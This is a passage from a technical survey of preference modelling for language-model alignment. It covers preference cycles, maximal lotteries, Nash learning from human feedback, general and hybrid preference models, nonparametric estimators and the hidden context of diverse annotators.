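This is a preference cycle. A score would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

Each of the three responses beats one rival with probability 2/3 and loses to the other with probability 2/3, so each has a Borda score of one half. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. If the fit and the training were exact, equal scores would leave the policy unchanged. Real fits are noisy, though, and a small penalty weight magnifies the noise. With λ = 0.01, an accidental score gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds of one response against another by about 148.

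*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* reports an experiment with this cycle. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name its favourite of three colours, and trained it on 2,048 synthetic comparisons from a population with cyclic preferences. After standard RLHF, the model always gave the same colour, green in that run, though nothing in the population's preferences favoured green.

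### Choosing a mixture

When every response loses to some other response, a policy can still mix them sensibly. Define the majority margin as M(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y). A maximal lottery is a probability distribution p over responses whose average margin is never negative, whichever response z it meets:

Σ p(y) · M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every z

In the cycle, each margin is 1/3 in one direction and −1/3 in the other. The condition becomes p(C) ≥ p(B) against A, p(A) ≥ p(C) against B, and p(B) ≥ p(A) against C. All three can hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the maximal lottery gives each response one third. In the colour experiment, a training method designed to reach the maximal lottery produced each colour about 33% of the time.

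Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. Halpern and colleagues note that others have since rediscovered it under different names, such as the "von Neumann winner" in machine learning.

A maximal lottery does not assign probability in proportion to each group's size. If the three groups are instead 40%, 30% and 30% of annotators, the margins become 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 0.4, B gets 0.2 and C gets 0.4. C is as likely as A even though the largest group ranks C last. C is also twice as likely as B, although each is the favourite of 30% of annotators.

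The lottery responds smoothly to small changes in the population. With shares of 34%, 33% and 33%, it gives A a probability of 0.34, B 0.32 and C 0.34. The Bradley-Terry fit puts A narrowly ahead, and training on it without a penalty would produce a policy that always chooses A. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) use a similar near-tie in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* to argue that the mixture reflects a divided population better than a single winner does.

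### Training as a game between two policies

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is a way to train a language model towards such a mixture. Munos and colleagues first build a preference model by prompting a language model to say which of two answers is better, then fine-tuning it on human picks. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best prediction for any pair is its win probability, whatever mix of pairs the developer collected. The scores from a misspecified Bradley-Terry fit change with that mix. With finite data, though, a pairwise model predicts worse on kinds of pairs it has rarely seen, and its flexibility means it has more to estimate.

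The next step is to compare whole policies. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that an annotator prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. Two players each choose a policy. One receives P(π ≻ π′) and the other receives the remainder, 1 − P(π ≻ π′). Training looks for

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

which is the policy with the best result against its most dangerous rival. The payoffs always add up to one, so subtracting ½ from each makes this a zero-sum game. The players have the same options, so neither can guarantee itself more than ½. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy secures at least ½ against every rival. If both players choose it, neither can gain by switching alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

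For a single prompt, this is again the maximal lottery. A margin is 2P − 1, so winning at least half the time against every rival means having no negative average margin, and vice versa. *Jackpot!* proves this equivalence and extends it to annotators who are indifferent between two responses, provided they pick each with equal probability.

In practice, the developer adds a penalty for distance from the reference policy π₀, as in ordinary RLHF. The penalty reduces each player's payoff by τ times the KL divergence of its policy from π₀. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium.

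Finding that equilibrium takes some care. If a policy simply learned to beat its current self, a cycle could send it round in circles: a policy that leans towards A makes C the best reply, a lean towards C makes B the best reply, and a lean towards B brings back A. The proposed algorithm, Nash-MD, trains against a blend m of the current policy and the reference policy:

m(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · π₀(y)^(ητ)

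πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ m))

Here η is the step size. The blend pulls the policy back towards π₀, and the exponential raises the probability of responses that tend to be preferred to the blend's. With suitable step sizes, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). The latest policy itself converges, so the developer doesn't have to store and average earlier copies of a large model.

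To train a real language model, the developer samples one response from the policy and one from the opponent. The policy's reward is the predicted probability that its response wins, minus ½ and minus the penalty. Reinforcement learning therefore still uses one number per response, but that number changes as the opponent changes, while an ordinary reward model's scores stay fixed throughout training.

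Maximising the average score and maximising the win rate can favour different policies even where the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy always produces responses with a score of 0. Another produces a response scoring 3 with probability 0.6 and one scoring −10 with probability 0.4. The second policy wins about 57% of comparisons, but its average score is −2.2. Given only these two policies, NLHF would favour the second. Someone worried about very bad answers would prefer the first, so for them the average score is the better objective here.

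Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat the RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons. Plain self-play won 48.9%, and a policy trained only to beat the initial model won 14.8%. These figures show that the choice of opponent matters a great deal. They are weaker evidence on whether games are better than scores, because the two approaches used different learned models and the researchers did not tune the settings closely. The researchers state that they were not trying to show that one approach is superior.

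### The majority takes everything

In the running example, where 60% of annotators rank A first and 40% rank it last, the margins are 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for A over C and 1.0 for B over C. A policy that always produces A beats any policy that sometimes produces B or C, by 0.2 times the combined probability the other policy gives to B and C. The only equilibrium of the unpenalised game is therefore to produce A every time.

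So 40% of the annotators always get their last choice. The Bradley-Terry fit makes errors on individual pairs, but the response it ranks first is nobody's last choice. The colour experiments in *Jackpot!* include this exact pattern of preferences. In them, RLHF converged almost entirely on the compromise, while the lottery method converged almost entirely on the majority's favourite.

The game repairs the defect that let C's presence decide the result. When the researchers removed the colour that corresponds to C, both methods chose the majority's favourite. Adding it back reversed the RLHF result and left the lottery unchanged. An added option can still change the lottery in other cases, however. In the three-group cycle, the lottery would always choose A if the only options were A and B, because two thirds prefer A, but adding C would cut A's probability to one third. Similarly, Halpern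 and colleagues report that exact copies of a response do no harm to a maximal lottery, but near-copies can change it however close they are.

A penalty for moving away from the reference policy makes the result less extreme. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium is about 64% A, 31% B and 5% C. With τ at 0.01, A gets more than 99.9%. B keeps a substantial share in the first case only because the reference policy already produced it and the penalty discourages change. If the reference policy rarely produced B, the minority would be left with much less.

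The same thing happens with only two responses and a split of 51 to 49. The majority's response takes all the probability in the unpenalised game, so dropping the score does not by itself protect a minority. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, discuss a five-person version of the running example. They grant that both methods collapse onto a single response, but regard the majority's favourite as the better one to collapse onto. That judgment needs a reason beyond the picks, because the picks don't show how much the 40% lose. (NLHF does have a strong worst-case guarantee on average benefit, under the assumption that each annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.)

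### When the game produces a mixture

Liu and colleagues show that, leaving exact ties aside, the unpenalised equilibrium of NLHF is a mixture of responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. Any such mixture contains at least three responses.

A cycle does not guarantee a mixed equilibrium. If A, B and C form a cycle but a fourth response beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, the equilibrium puts all the probability on the fourth. A mixed equilibrium can also leave out a response that belongs to a cycle. In another of their examples, four responses form a single cycle, but the equilibrium gives one third to each of three and nothing to the last. That last response beats one of the three by two to one but loses to the other two by the same margin, so it wins less than half the time against the mixture.

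They also ask when a score is impossible, requiring only that whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred one has the higher score. This is a weaker requirement than matching the win probabilities. Without ties, such a score exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. In the running example, scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C agree with every majority, but the Bradley-Terry fit doesn't find them. The example is therefore an objection to how developers fit scores, and a developer could answer it by taking a majority vote on each pair first. That would not help with the three-group cycle, which is an objection to scores themselves because no scores can agree with every majority in it.

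The strength of that objection depends on how common cycles are. Three responses can be ranked in six ways. If every division of a population among these six rankings is equally likely, about 6% of divisions produce a cycle. For larger numbers of responses, Liu and colleagues assume that each annotator draws a ranking at random from a Luce model, which gives every response a positive weight and fills the ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay within fixed bounds and the number of annotators is fixed at three or more, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, and the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero. With three annotators, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.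 With many annotators, it falls at close to one over the number of responses.

These theorems are weaker support for this view than they seem, because their cycles come from having a few people rank a great many responses. Under a Luce model with weights λ, a random annotator prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley-Terry model, with log λ as the score. If the weights differ, a large population of such annotators would have no cycles, and its Condorcet winner would be the response with the largest weight. NLHF fitted to that population would put all its probability on that response.

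Whether such cycles count against scores depends on whom the policy is meant to serve. If it must serve only the annotators, say a committee of five, their cycles are real and no score can represent them. If the annotators are a sample from a wider public that the policy is meant to serve, the cycles are estimation error, and a score is the right model of that public. The 6% figure does concern whole populations, but it assumes that every possible division of opinion is equally likely, and nothing suggests that this is true of real populations. How often real majorities form cycles is an empirical question that these results don't settle.

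### Two numbers instead of one

A model that reads two responses together needs a separate run for every pair, which takes a lot of computation when there are many candidates. Its prediction can also change when the two responses swap places in the input, because a language model reads text in order. Shuffling the order during training reduces this effect but does not remove it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with what they call the General Preference Model. It reads each response once, along with the prompt, and returns a short list of numbers, called an embedding. In the simplest version, response y gets the pair (a, b) and response y′ gets (a′, b′). The log-odds that y beats y′ are

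s(y, y′) = a·b′ − b·a′

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the output, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two win probabilities always add up to one. Comparing a response with itself gives zero, which means even odds.

If b is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a − a′, which is the Bradley-Terry model with a as the score. If the pairs (a, b) lie on a circle instead, the formula depends on the angle between them, and cycles become possible. For example, if A, B and C are equally spaced round a circle whose squared radius is 0.8, each has log-odds of about 0.69 against the next. That is a win probability of 2/3, so the model reproduces the three-group cycle.

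With larger embeddings, the model adds up several such two-number comparisons, weighting each according to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k numbers per response are enough to reproduce any finite log-odds among k responses. The number of model runs still grows only in proportion to the number of responses, because comparing two embeddings is simple arithmetic.

The paper tested the General Preference Model on four datasets built from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses with ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The ratings were arranged so that each prompt's three responses formed a cycle. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the test comparisons correctly in all four datasets, and the Bradley-Terry model between 50.0% and 62.9%. A strict ranking can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so a model that gives each response a score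 could not exceed 67%. The Bradley-Terry model came fairly close to that ceiling on three of the four datasets, though the paper likens its results to random guessing. The experiment confirms that the new model can learn cycles that were deliberately built into the data.

RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, gave more mixed results:

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model, best embedding size |
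|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.85% | 82.29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.56% | 91.90% |

The gain shrinks from 7.44 points with the smaller base model to 1.34 with the larger one. These figures are for the best of four embedding sizes, though all four beat the Bradley-Terry model on average with both base models. Most of the improvement came from the two chat categories. On reasoning, the Bradley-Terry version of the larger model scored slightly higher than every alternative. Each RewardBench question compares two responses, and a single pair cannot contain a cycle. A score could in principle answer every such question correctly, so the gain is evidence that the richer output helps a model learn or generalise, but not that the test data contain cycles.

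Training a language model on the General Preference Model's predictions raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference model under two training methods, two model sizes and three rounds of training. The General Preference Model produced the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons. It also produced longer responses, which automatic judges tend to favour, and it did worse in 10 of the 12 comparisons when the win rate was corrected for length. In the last round with the larger model and their own training method, using the General Preference Model raised the raw win rate from 38.56% to 41.54% but lowered the corrected one from 40.37% to 38.98%, and made responses 65% longer. The policy's advantage may therefore come mostly from writing longer responses.

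### Putting a score back in

The General Preference Model can't always represent a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it. With two numbers per response, the responses that a given one beats all lie on one side of a line through the origin. The members of a cycle surround the origin, so they can't all be on the same side. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that longer embeddings can represent some such cases, but that for any fixed length there is a cycle that can't be represented together with a response that beats all its members.

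Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score to the embedding:

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + c(y, y′)

where c is a skew-symmetric comparison of the kind above. A large enough r lets one response beat every member of a cycle, however complicated the cycle is. The design follows from a theorem in game theory: any set of pairwise log-odds splits uniquely into a part that comes from scores and a part that averages to zero for every response.

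The cycle with groups of 40%, 30% and 30% can be split this way. Its log-odds are 0.85 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A. The score part gives A 0.15, B 0 and C −0.15, which reflects A's slight overall advantage. Subtracting the differences between these scores leaves a pure cycle that no ranking can represent, with log-odds of 0.70 for A over B, B over C and C over A.

Huang and colleagues first tried synthetic data with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%, then to 100%. A model that has learned only the three pairs involving the dominant response and guesses the other three is right 75% of the time, which would explain the two stages. The hybrid reached 75% sooner than the General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy.

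On RewardBench 2, a harder test that mostly asks for the best of four responses, the differences were small:

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

With the larger base model, the General Preference Model had no advantage over a plain score. The hybrid's lead of 0.85 points is also no bigger than the effect of minor design choices. Removing a restriction on the length of the embeddings from a slightly larger hybrid raised its result from 70.67% to 71.25%, above the best figure for the full design. The two parts are also not fully separate in practice. The theory requires the embeddings to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the "cyclic" part was probably representing some of the ranking.

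The gains in training were larger. With a Gemma 2B preference model, the hybrid combined with a new training schedule scored 46.8% on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 42.1% for the General Preference Model and 40.9% for Bradley-Terry, both used with an existing self-play method. Some of that lead comes from the schedule. On AlpacaEval 2.0, adding the schedule raised the hybrid's length-corrected win rate by 1.75 points, to 44.75%.

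The schedule changes the weight of each part of the hybrid. In round t, it multiplies the score part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. In the first round, the score part counts double and the cyclic part doesn't count at all. By the third and last round, the weights are about 1.58 and 0.42. The best training results reported for a model built to represent cycles therefore come from a procedure that relies mainly on the model's score part.

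## The view that the data should decide the form of the model

A developer who doubts the Bradley-Terry form can let the data determine the form instead of choosing another in advance. Statisticians often assume only as much as they need and estimate the rest, and several researchers have done this with preference data. Their proposals are all called "nonparametric" or "semiparametric", but they relax different assumptions. One keeps a score for each response and estimates the link function from the data. Another drops the scores and assumes only that the responses have an order. The most permissive proposal estimates every win probability freely, then computes whatever summary the developer wants, such as the Borda score.

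### One score, unknown link

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, keeps the assumption that a win probability depends on the difference between two scores, but allows any increasing link function. This flexibility can matter because, although the normal link is nearly interchangeable with the logistic link, others can differ much more from it.

Suppose three responses have true scores of 3, 1 and 0, and annotators lean towards a position on the screen. Half of them treat the response on the left as if it scored 1.5 points more, and the other half do the same for the response on the right. Otherwise they follow a steep logistic curve. For a true gap of t, the win probability is then

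½ σ(4(t − 1.5)) + ½ σ(4(t + 1.5))

The middle response beats the lowest with probability 0.56, and the top response beats the middle one with probability 0.94 and the lowest almost always. A Bradley-Terry model fit to these probabilities ranks the responses correctly, but it makes the reward gap between the top and middle responses nearly ten times the gap between the middle and lowest, when the true gap is only twice as large. A policy trained on those scores would hardly distinguish the two lower responses. Kallus tested the method on a range of link functions, and the one that produces these probabilities is the most distorted.

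Comparisons of only two responses can't identify the link function, because a big gap in scores with a flat link can give the same win probability as a small gap with a steep one. With three responses, the gap between the highest and lowest scores must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. Rescaling the gaps by a function m preserves this only if m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), and an increasing function satisfies that only if it multiplies every gap by the same constant. So if the data contain a rich enough variety of gaps, they determine the scores up to a common scale and a constant for each prompt. The constants don't affect the policy, and the developer fixes the scale separately by choosing how far the policy may move from the reference policy.

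### Learning the policy without the link

Like direct preference optimization, Kallus's approach skips the separate reward model. For a candidate policy π, define an index for each comparison:

t = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) − log(π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x))

For the best policy within the allowed distance from π₀, this index is the true score gap divided by a constant. The win probability is therefore Ψ(t) for some unknown increasing function Ψ, which absorbs the constant. Econometricians call this a single-index model because the prompt and the two responses affect the pick only through one number. Training looks for the policy whose index best explains the picks, and Kallus gives three ways to find this policy.

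The most direct method is to refit the link function for each candidate policy. The developer sorts the comparisons by their index, finds the non-decreasing curve that makes the observed choices most probable, and keeps the policy with the highest likelihood. This method converges to the best policy as data accumulate, but the proof gives no rate of convergence, and the objective is rough and hard to optimise.

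A smoother method estimates the curve by regressing the picks on the index. It is designed so that errors in the curve have only a second-order effect, which means halving them cuts their effect to roughly a quarter. The regression fits an index and its mirror image, which reverses every preference, equally well, so the developer checks afterwards that a higher index goes with more wins.

The ranking method does not need to know the link, the curve that turns a gap between responses into a probability of winning. If the link is increasing, a larger gap means more frequent wins, so the right index is the one that best separates comparisons the first response won from those it lost. Let sᵢ be the index of comparison i, with the preferred response placed first. Direct preference optimization minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(−sᵢ)) over comparisons, while the practical version of the ranking method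 minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(−sᵢ − sⱼ)) over pairs of comparisons.

For simple classes of policies, the errors of the regression and ranking methods both shrink at about 1/√n with n comparisons, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For rich classes, the ranking guarantee can be much weaker. In one case that Kallus works out, the error bound shrinks at n^(−1/4) for regression and n^(−1/12) for ranking, so halving it takes 16 times as much data with regression and 4,096 times as much with ranking. These theorems assume that the class contains the best policy and that training finds the exact optimum. The ranking theorem applies to an exact ranking objective that gradient methods can't optimise directly, not to the practical version above.

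Kallus tested the methods on simulated picks, with a link that ranged from logistic to the distorted one above. In a small synthetic problem with ten possible responses and 1,000 comparisons, all the methods did well when the link was logistic. Direct preference optimization got worse as the distortion grew, while the regression method did best throughout. A second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 5,000 prompts and used an existing reward model as the true reward. Direct preference optimization again got worse with distortion. Of the new methods, the ranking method was the most stable, and the other two were noisy. Kallus ran only four replications and advises reading the results qualitatively. Both experiments generated the picks from a chosen formula, so the results are evidence that the methods can handle a distorted link, but they don't show that human annotators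 have one.

### Why no link fits the running example

The running example violates strong transitivity, so no model based on score differences can fit it, even with a free link. A beats B more than half the time, so A needs the higher score, and its gap over C must be larger than B's. B always beats C, so under any increasing link A would always beat C too, but A beats C only 60% of the time. The model fails even though the order A, B, C agrees with every majority.

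A free link can still come close. Suppose a developer fits the scores and the link to this prompt alone, with equal weight on each pair. One best fit scores B at 3, A at 2 and C at 0, with a link that gives win probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0 for score gaps of 1, 2 and 3.

| Pair | True win probability | Bradley-Terry fit | Free-link fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
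| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The total divergence from the true probabilities falls from 0.33 to 0.02, and two of the three pairs are exactly right. Yet B still scores above A, so a policy trained on these scores would still favour the compromise over the majority's first choice. If the developer insisted on putting A above B, the best link would give 0.8 for both A over C and B over C, and the divergence would go back up to 0.33. A large improvement in predicting picks can therefore leave the ranking untouched. (In practice all prompts share one link, so the fit to any one of them would usually be worse than this.)

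The difficulty arises because the two groups disagree only about A. Kallus's model can include differences between people, but only as random variation around a common score, and that variation can't depend on which responses are shown.

### Assuming only an order

The next step is to drop the score difference and assume only strong stochastic transitivity, which requires a higher-ranked response to do at least as well as a lower-ranked one against any third response. Shah and colleagues studied how much additional data this weaker assumption requires. They considered n responses, with one comparison for every pair, and measured the average squared error in the estimated win probabilities.

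Under a Bradley-Terry model, the best achievable error is of order 1/n. Under strong transitivity it is also of order 1/n, apart from a factor of at most log² n, even though strong transitivity allows a much larger family of models. A rough reason is that choosing one of the n! possible orders takes only about n log n bits, while the number of comparisons grows as n².

Weaker assumptions don't have this advantage. Shah and colleagues show that under weak or moderate transitivity, the worst-case error is almost as bad as with no assumption. Weak transitivity, for example, fixes which side of one half each probability lies on but not how far away it is, so comparisons of other pairs can't help to estimate that distance.

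The remaining problem is computation. The estimator that reaches the best rate searches every possible order of the responses for the closest strongly transitive probabilities, and twenty responses have about 2.4 quintillion orders. Shah and colleagues also analysed a fast method that treats the picks as a matrix and keeps only its strongest patterns, but its error shrinks only as 1/√n. *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* (Mao, Pananjady and Wainwright, 2018) introduced a better method, and *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time* (Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen, 2023) reached the best rate so far for a fast algorithm. The last column ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

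| Method | Error rate | Value for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest patterns in the matrix | n^(−1/2) | 0.100 |
| Mao and colleagues | n^(−3/4) | 0.032 |
| Pilliat and colleagues | n^(−5/6) | 0.022 |
| Search over all orders | n^(−1) | 0.010 |

Carpentier and Verzelen (2025) write in *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking* that an important open problem is whether a fast algorithm can close the remaining gap in a closely related model, where the rows and columns of the matrix have separate orders.

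These results suit a leaderboard better than a reward model. If annotators compare each pair only with probability p, the optimal error becomes roughly 1/(pn), where pn is about the number of comparisons per response. When each response appears in a single comparison, as is common in preference datasets for language models, pn is about 1 and the error bound is too large to be useful. A reward model can learn from so few comparisons because it shares parameters across responses, but a ranking of a fixed list cannot score a new response.

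The weaker assumption does not help with the running example either. For three responses, strong transitivity allows exactly the win probabilities that some non-decreasing link allows, so the closest fit again puts B on top. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) proposes giving up transitivity as well. It instead assumes that the comparison matrix is approximately low-rank, which means that a few numbers per response nearly determine it, much like the embeddings in the General Preference Model.

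### Free win probabilities and a chosen summary

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* separates two steps that a Bradley-Terry fit combines. First, a flexible machine-learning model predicts how often each item beats each other item, without requiring the predictions for different pairs to fit together. The developer then chooses a function F that turns those win probabilities into scores. The items in the paper are language models on a leaderboard, compared over many prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to three responses.

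With unlimited data, the first step would recover the running example's probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0 exactly, but the winner would still depend on how the second step summarizes them. The Borda score puts B first, with 0.7 against 0.6 for A. Another summary, Rank Centrality, is based on a hypothetical person who keeps moving from one response to another, choosing each destination with probability proportional to how often it beats the current response. A response's score is the share of time the person spends there in the long run. In the paper's version the person always moves, and A comes first with 0.43 to B's 0.35. If the person instead draws a random rival each time and stays put when the current response wins, B comes first with 0.46 to A's 0.43.

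So the data can determine the probabilities, but the developer has to choose how to summarize them. This is an argument for the method as much as against it, because the developer has to make that choice openly, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit applies Borda's rule even if nobody chose it.

The paper's main technical contribution is a correction for bias. Flexible models make systematic errors, and these carry over into the scores. To remove them, the method adds a term based on the gap between actual picks and predictions:

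score = average over prompts of [ F(p̂) + Σ (1/q) · J · (pick − p̂) ]

Here p̂ is the predicted win probability, q is the probability that annotators label the pair on that prompt, and J is how much the score changes when that win probability changes. The sum runs over the pairs that annotators labelled.

Suppose A, B and C are language models, and the predictor gives A a 0.7 chance against B when the truth is 0.6. Annotators label this pair on half of the prompts, and their picks average 0.1 below the predictions. Because q is one half, each labelled prompt counts double, so the correction to the win probability averages −0.1 over all prompts. A's Borda score is the average over two rivals, so J is one half, and the correction lowers the score from 0.65 to the true value of 0.60. The method fits the predictor on one part of the data and computes the correction on another, because the predictor's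 errors would look too small on picks it had memorised.

In simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 prompts, the correction cut the error in the scores by about half or more in nearly every case. Without it, intervals that should have contained the true scores 95% of the time did so in only 5% to 20% of runs. With it, they did so in 91% to 97% of runs for Borda scores and Rank Centrality, and in 85% to 90% for a Bradley-Terry summary. An estimator that assumed a Bradley-Terry model was the most accurate when the simulated data followed that model, but it lost this advantage when they did not.

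The researchers also applied the method to 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with 20 language models. The rankings mostly agreed with the published one, but the Bradley-Terry summary differed from it more than the other two. There is no true ranking to check against, so the result shows only that the choice of summary also affects rankings on real data.

The guarantees require F to be smooth, which excludes Copeland's count of majority wins because that count jumps when a win probability crosses one half. They also require every pair to have a reasonable chance of being labeled, since dividing by a tiny q makes the correction unstable. Finally, they require that whether annotators label a pair doesn't depend on which response they would have picked, given the prompt. If people tend to skip comparisons they find upsetting, for example, the correction may not remove the resulting bias.

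### Using a flexible model to steady a simple one

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use a similar correction in training. They keep a simple reward model, which they expect to be misspecified, and train a more flexible auxiliary model alongside it to predict picks. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), replaces the usual loss with

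loss on the actual picks − expected loss on the same pairs + expected loss on fresh pairs

The auxiliary model estimates how likely each pick is, which gives both expected losses. The fresh pairs come from the reference policy and need no human labels. If the reference policy also generated the labelled pairs, the two added terms cancel on average, so with unlimited data the loss has the same minimum as it would without them.

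VRPO helps because the fitted scores depend on the mix of pairs when the Bradley-Terry form is wrong. In a finite dataset, that mix varies by chance. In the running example, A may be compared with B more often than it would be on average under the reference policy. VRPO uses the auxiliary model to average over many more pairs, which removes much of this chance variation from the scores. If the reward model is correct, the theory predicts no improvement in large samples.

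Ye and colleagues express their guarantee through the policy's shortfall, the amount by which its average true reward falls below the best achievable. Apart from a small remainder, the expected shortfall is

shortfall of the closest model in the family + a term that grows with the variance of the estimates

VRPO reduces the second term, provided that the auxiliary model becomes accurate as data accumulate. The first term is the same as for the standard method. VRPO is therefore robust only in the narrow sense that it estimates the closest reward model with less noise. That model is no closer to the truth. In the running example, a perfect auxiliary model would predict that A beats B with probability 0.6, but the Bradley-Terry scores would still give the order B, A, C.

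VRPO still did well in tests. Ye and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of dialogues, with the General Preference Model as the auxiliary and a GPT model as the judge. VRPO's responses won 78% to 81% of comparisons with direct preference optimization, depending on how random the sampling was. Against the strongest of nine baselines, a variant designed for noisy labels, VRPO won 53% to 64%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses different prompts, VRPO and that baseline were closer still, with length-corrected win rates of 92.95% and 92.16% over the starting model.

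VRPO's gains were smaller in training on summaries of Reddit posts, where the reference policy differed from the one that had produced the data, so the two added terms no longer cancelled exactly. In theory, VRPO does not reduce the error from assuming the wrong form, so its large gains on dialogues suggest that much of the apparent damage from a bad model may be noise in fitting it. Repeating the comparison with much more data would test this directly, because VRPO's advantage should shrink if variance is the cause.

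### The picks still come from a pool

A more flexible model still can't distinguish disagreement between people from random picking. If half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every win probability is one half, just as it would be if everyone were indifferent and picked at random. The difference matters when choosing a response, because B is nobody's last choice in the divided population, whereas the indifferent population would be equally satisfied with any of the three.

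A nonparametric estimator with unlimited data would be exactly right about both populations and return the same numbers for each. Any summary computed from those numbers must be the same for both populations, and any policy trained on that summary from the same starting point must be the same too.

A record of who made each pick could separate the two populations. The evaluation method already lets win probabilities vary with the context of a comparison, and in principle that context could include facts about the annotator. The condition on labels then becomes harder to meet, because every kind of annotator needs a reasonable chance of judging every pair, and small groups supply few picks.

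## The view that differences between people should be modelled

Each of the two groups in the running example has consistent preferences. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce the first group's ranking, and scores of 0, 2 and 1 reproduce the second's. The problem arises only when a developer pools the picks and fits one set of scores to everybody. On this view, the faulty assumption is that annotators are interchangeable, and a developer can keep the Bradley-Terry model as long as different people can have different scores.

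Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, isolated this assumption with two simulated coffee drinkers. One likes iced coffee, the other likes hot coffee, and each chooses between cups exactly according to the Bradley-Terry model. For each comparison, the simulation draws one of the drinkers at random, offers two cups of random temperature, and records the pick but not the drinker. A model fitted to the pooled picks favours lukewarm coffee, which neither drinker enjoys. The iced-coffee drinker prefers lukewarm coffee to hot, and the hot-coffee drinker prefers it to iced, so it wins comparisons with both.

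The simulation also included a single drinker who likes both hot and iced coffee but dislikes anything in between. From that drinker's picks, the same kind of model correctly learned to favour both extremes. A model that gives each cup one score can therefore represent a liking for both extremes, and the lukewarm result comes from pooling two people's picks. Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect of pooling when they fine-tuned a small language model on picks from two synthetic annotators, one favouring short sentences and the other long ones. The model mostly learned to write sentences of medium length.

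### Hidden context

In the coffee simulation, the drinker's identity is hidden context because it affects the choice but is not part of the reward model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with higher stakes, a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company that makes it asks customers whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The change helps most users slightly but does much more harm to the students who need the money.

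Let u(y, z) be the value of response y in context z, where z might be the annotator's income. The win probability of y over y′ is the share of contexts in which u(y, z) is greater than u(y′, z), with ties counted as half. Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and lose 1 unit each from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units each. Mentioning the grant raises the average value by 3.2 units but loses 80% of comparisons.

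Pooled picks can't reveal those units, but a reward model that also receives the student's income doesn't need them. It can learn from the picks which kind of student prefers to hear about the grant and which kind doesn't.

Context in this sense includes who the annotator is, the day of the week, a momentary lapse of judgment, and the instructions that a particular team of annotators received. A developer can record only some of these.

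Pooling also gives annotators a reason to misreport. The pooled fit ranks responses by Borda score, so the 60% in the running example could get their favourite, A, ranked first by pretending to like B least. B's score would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, leaving A first with 0.6.

### A distribution of scores for each response

A reward model can represent that judgments vary with context even if nobody recorded the context. In distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a distribution of scores, meant to cover the scores it would receive in different contexts. Unlike uncertainty due to a small dataset, the spread of this distribution doesn't have to shrink as data accumulate.

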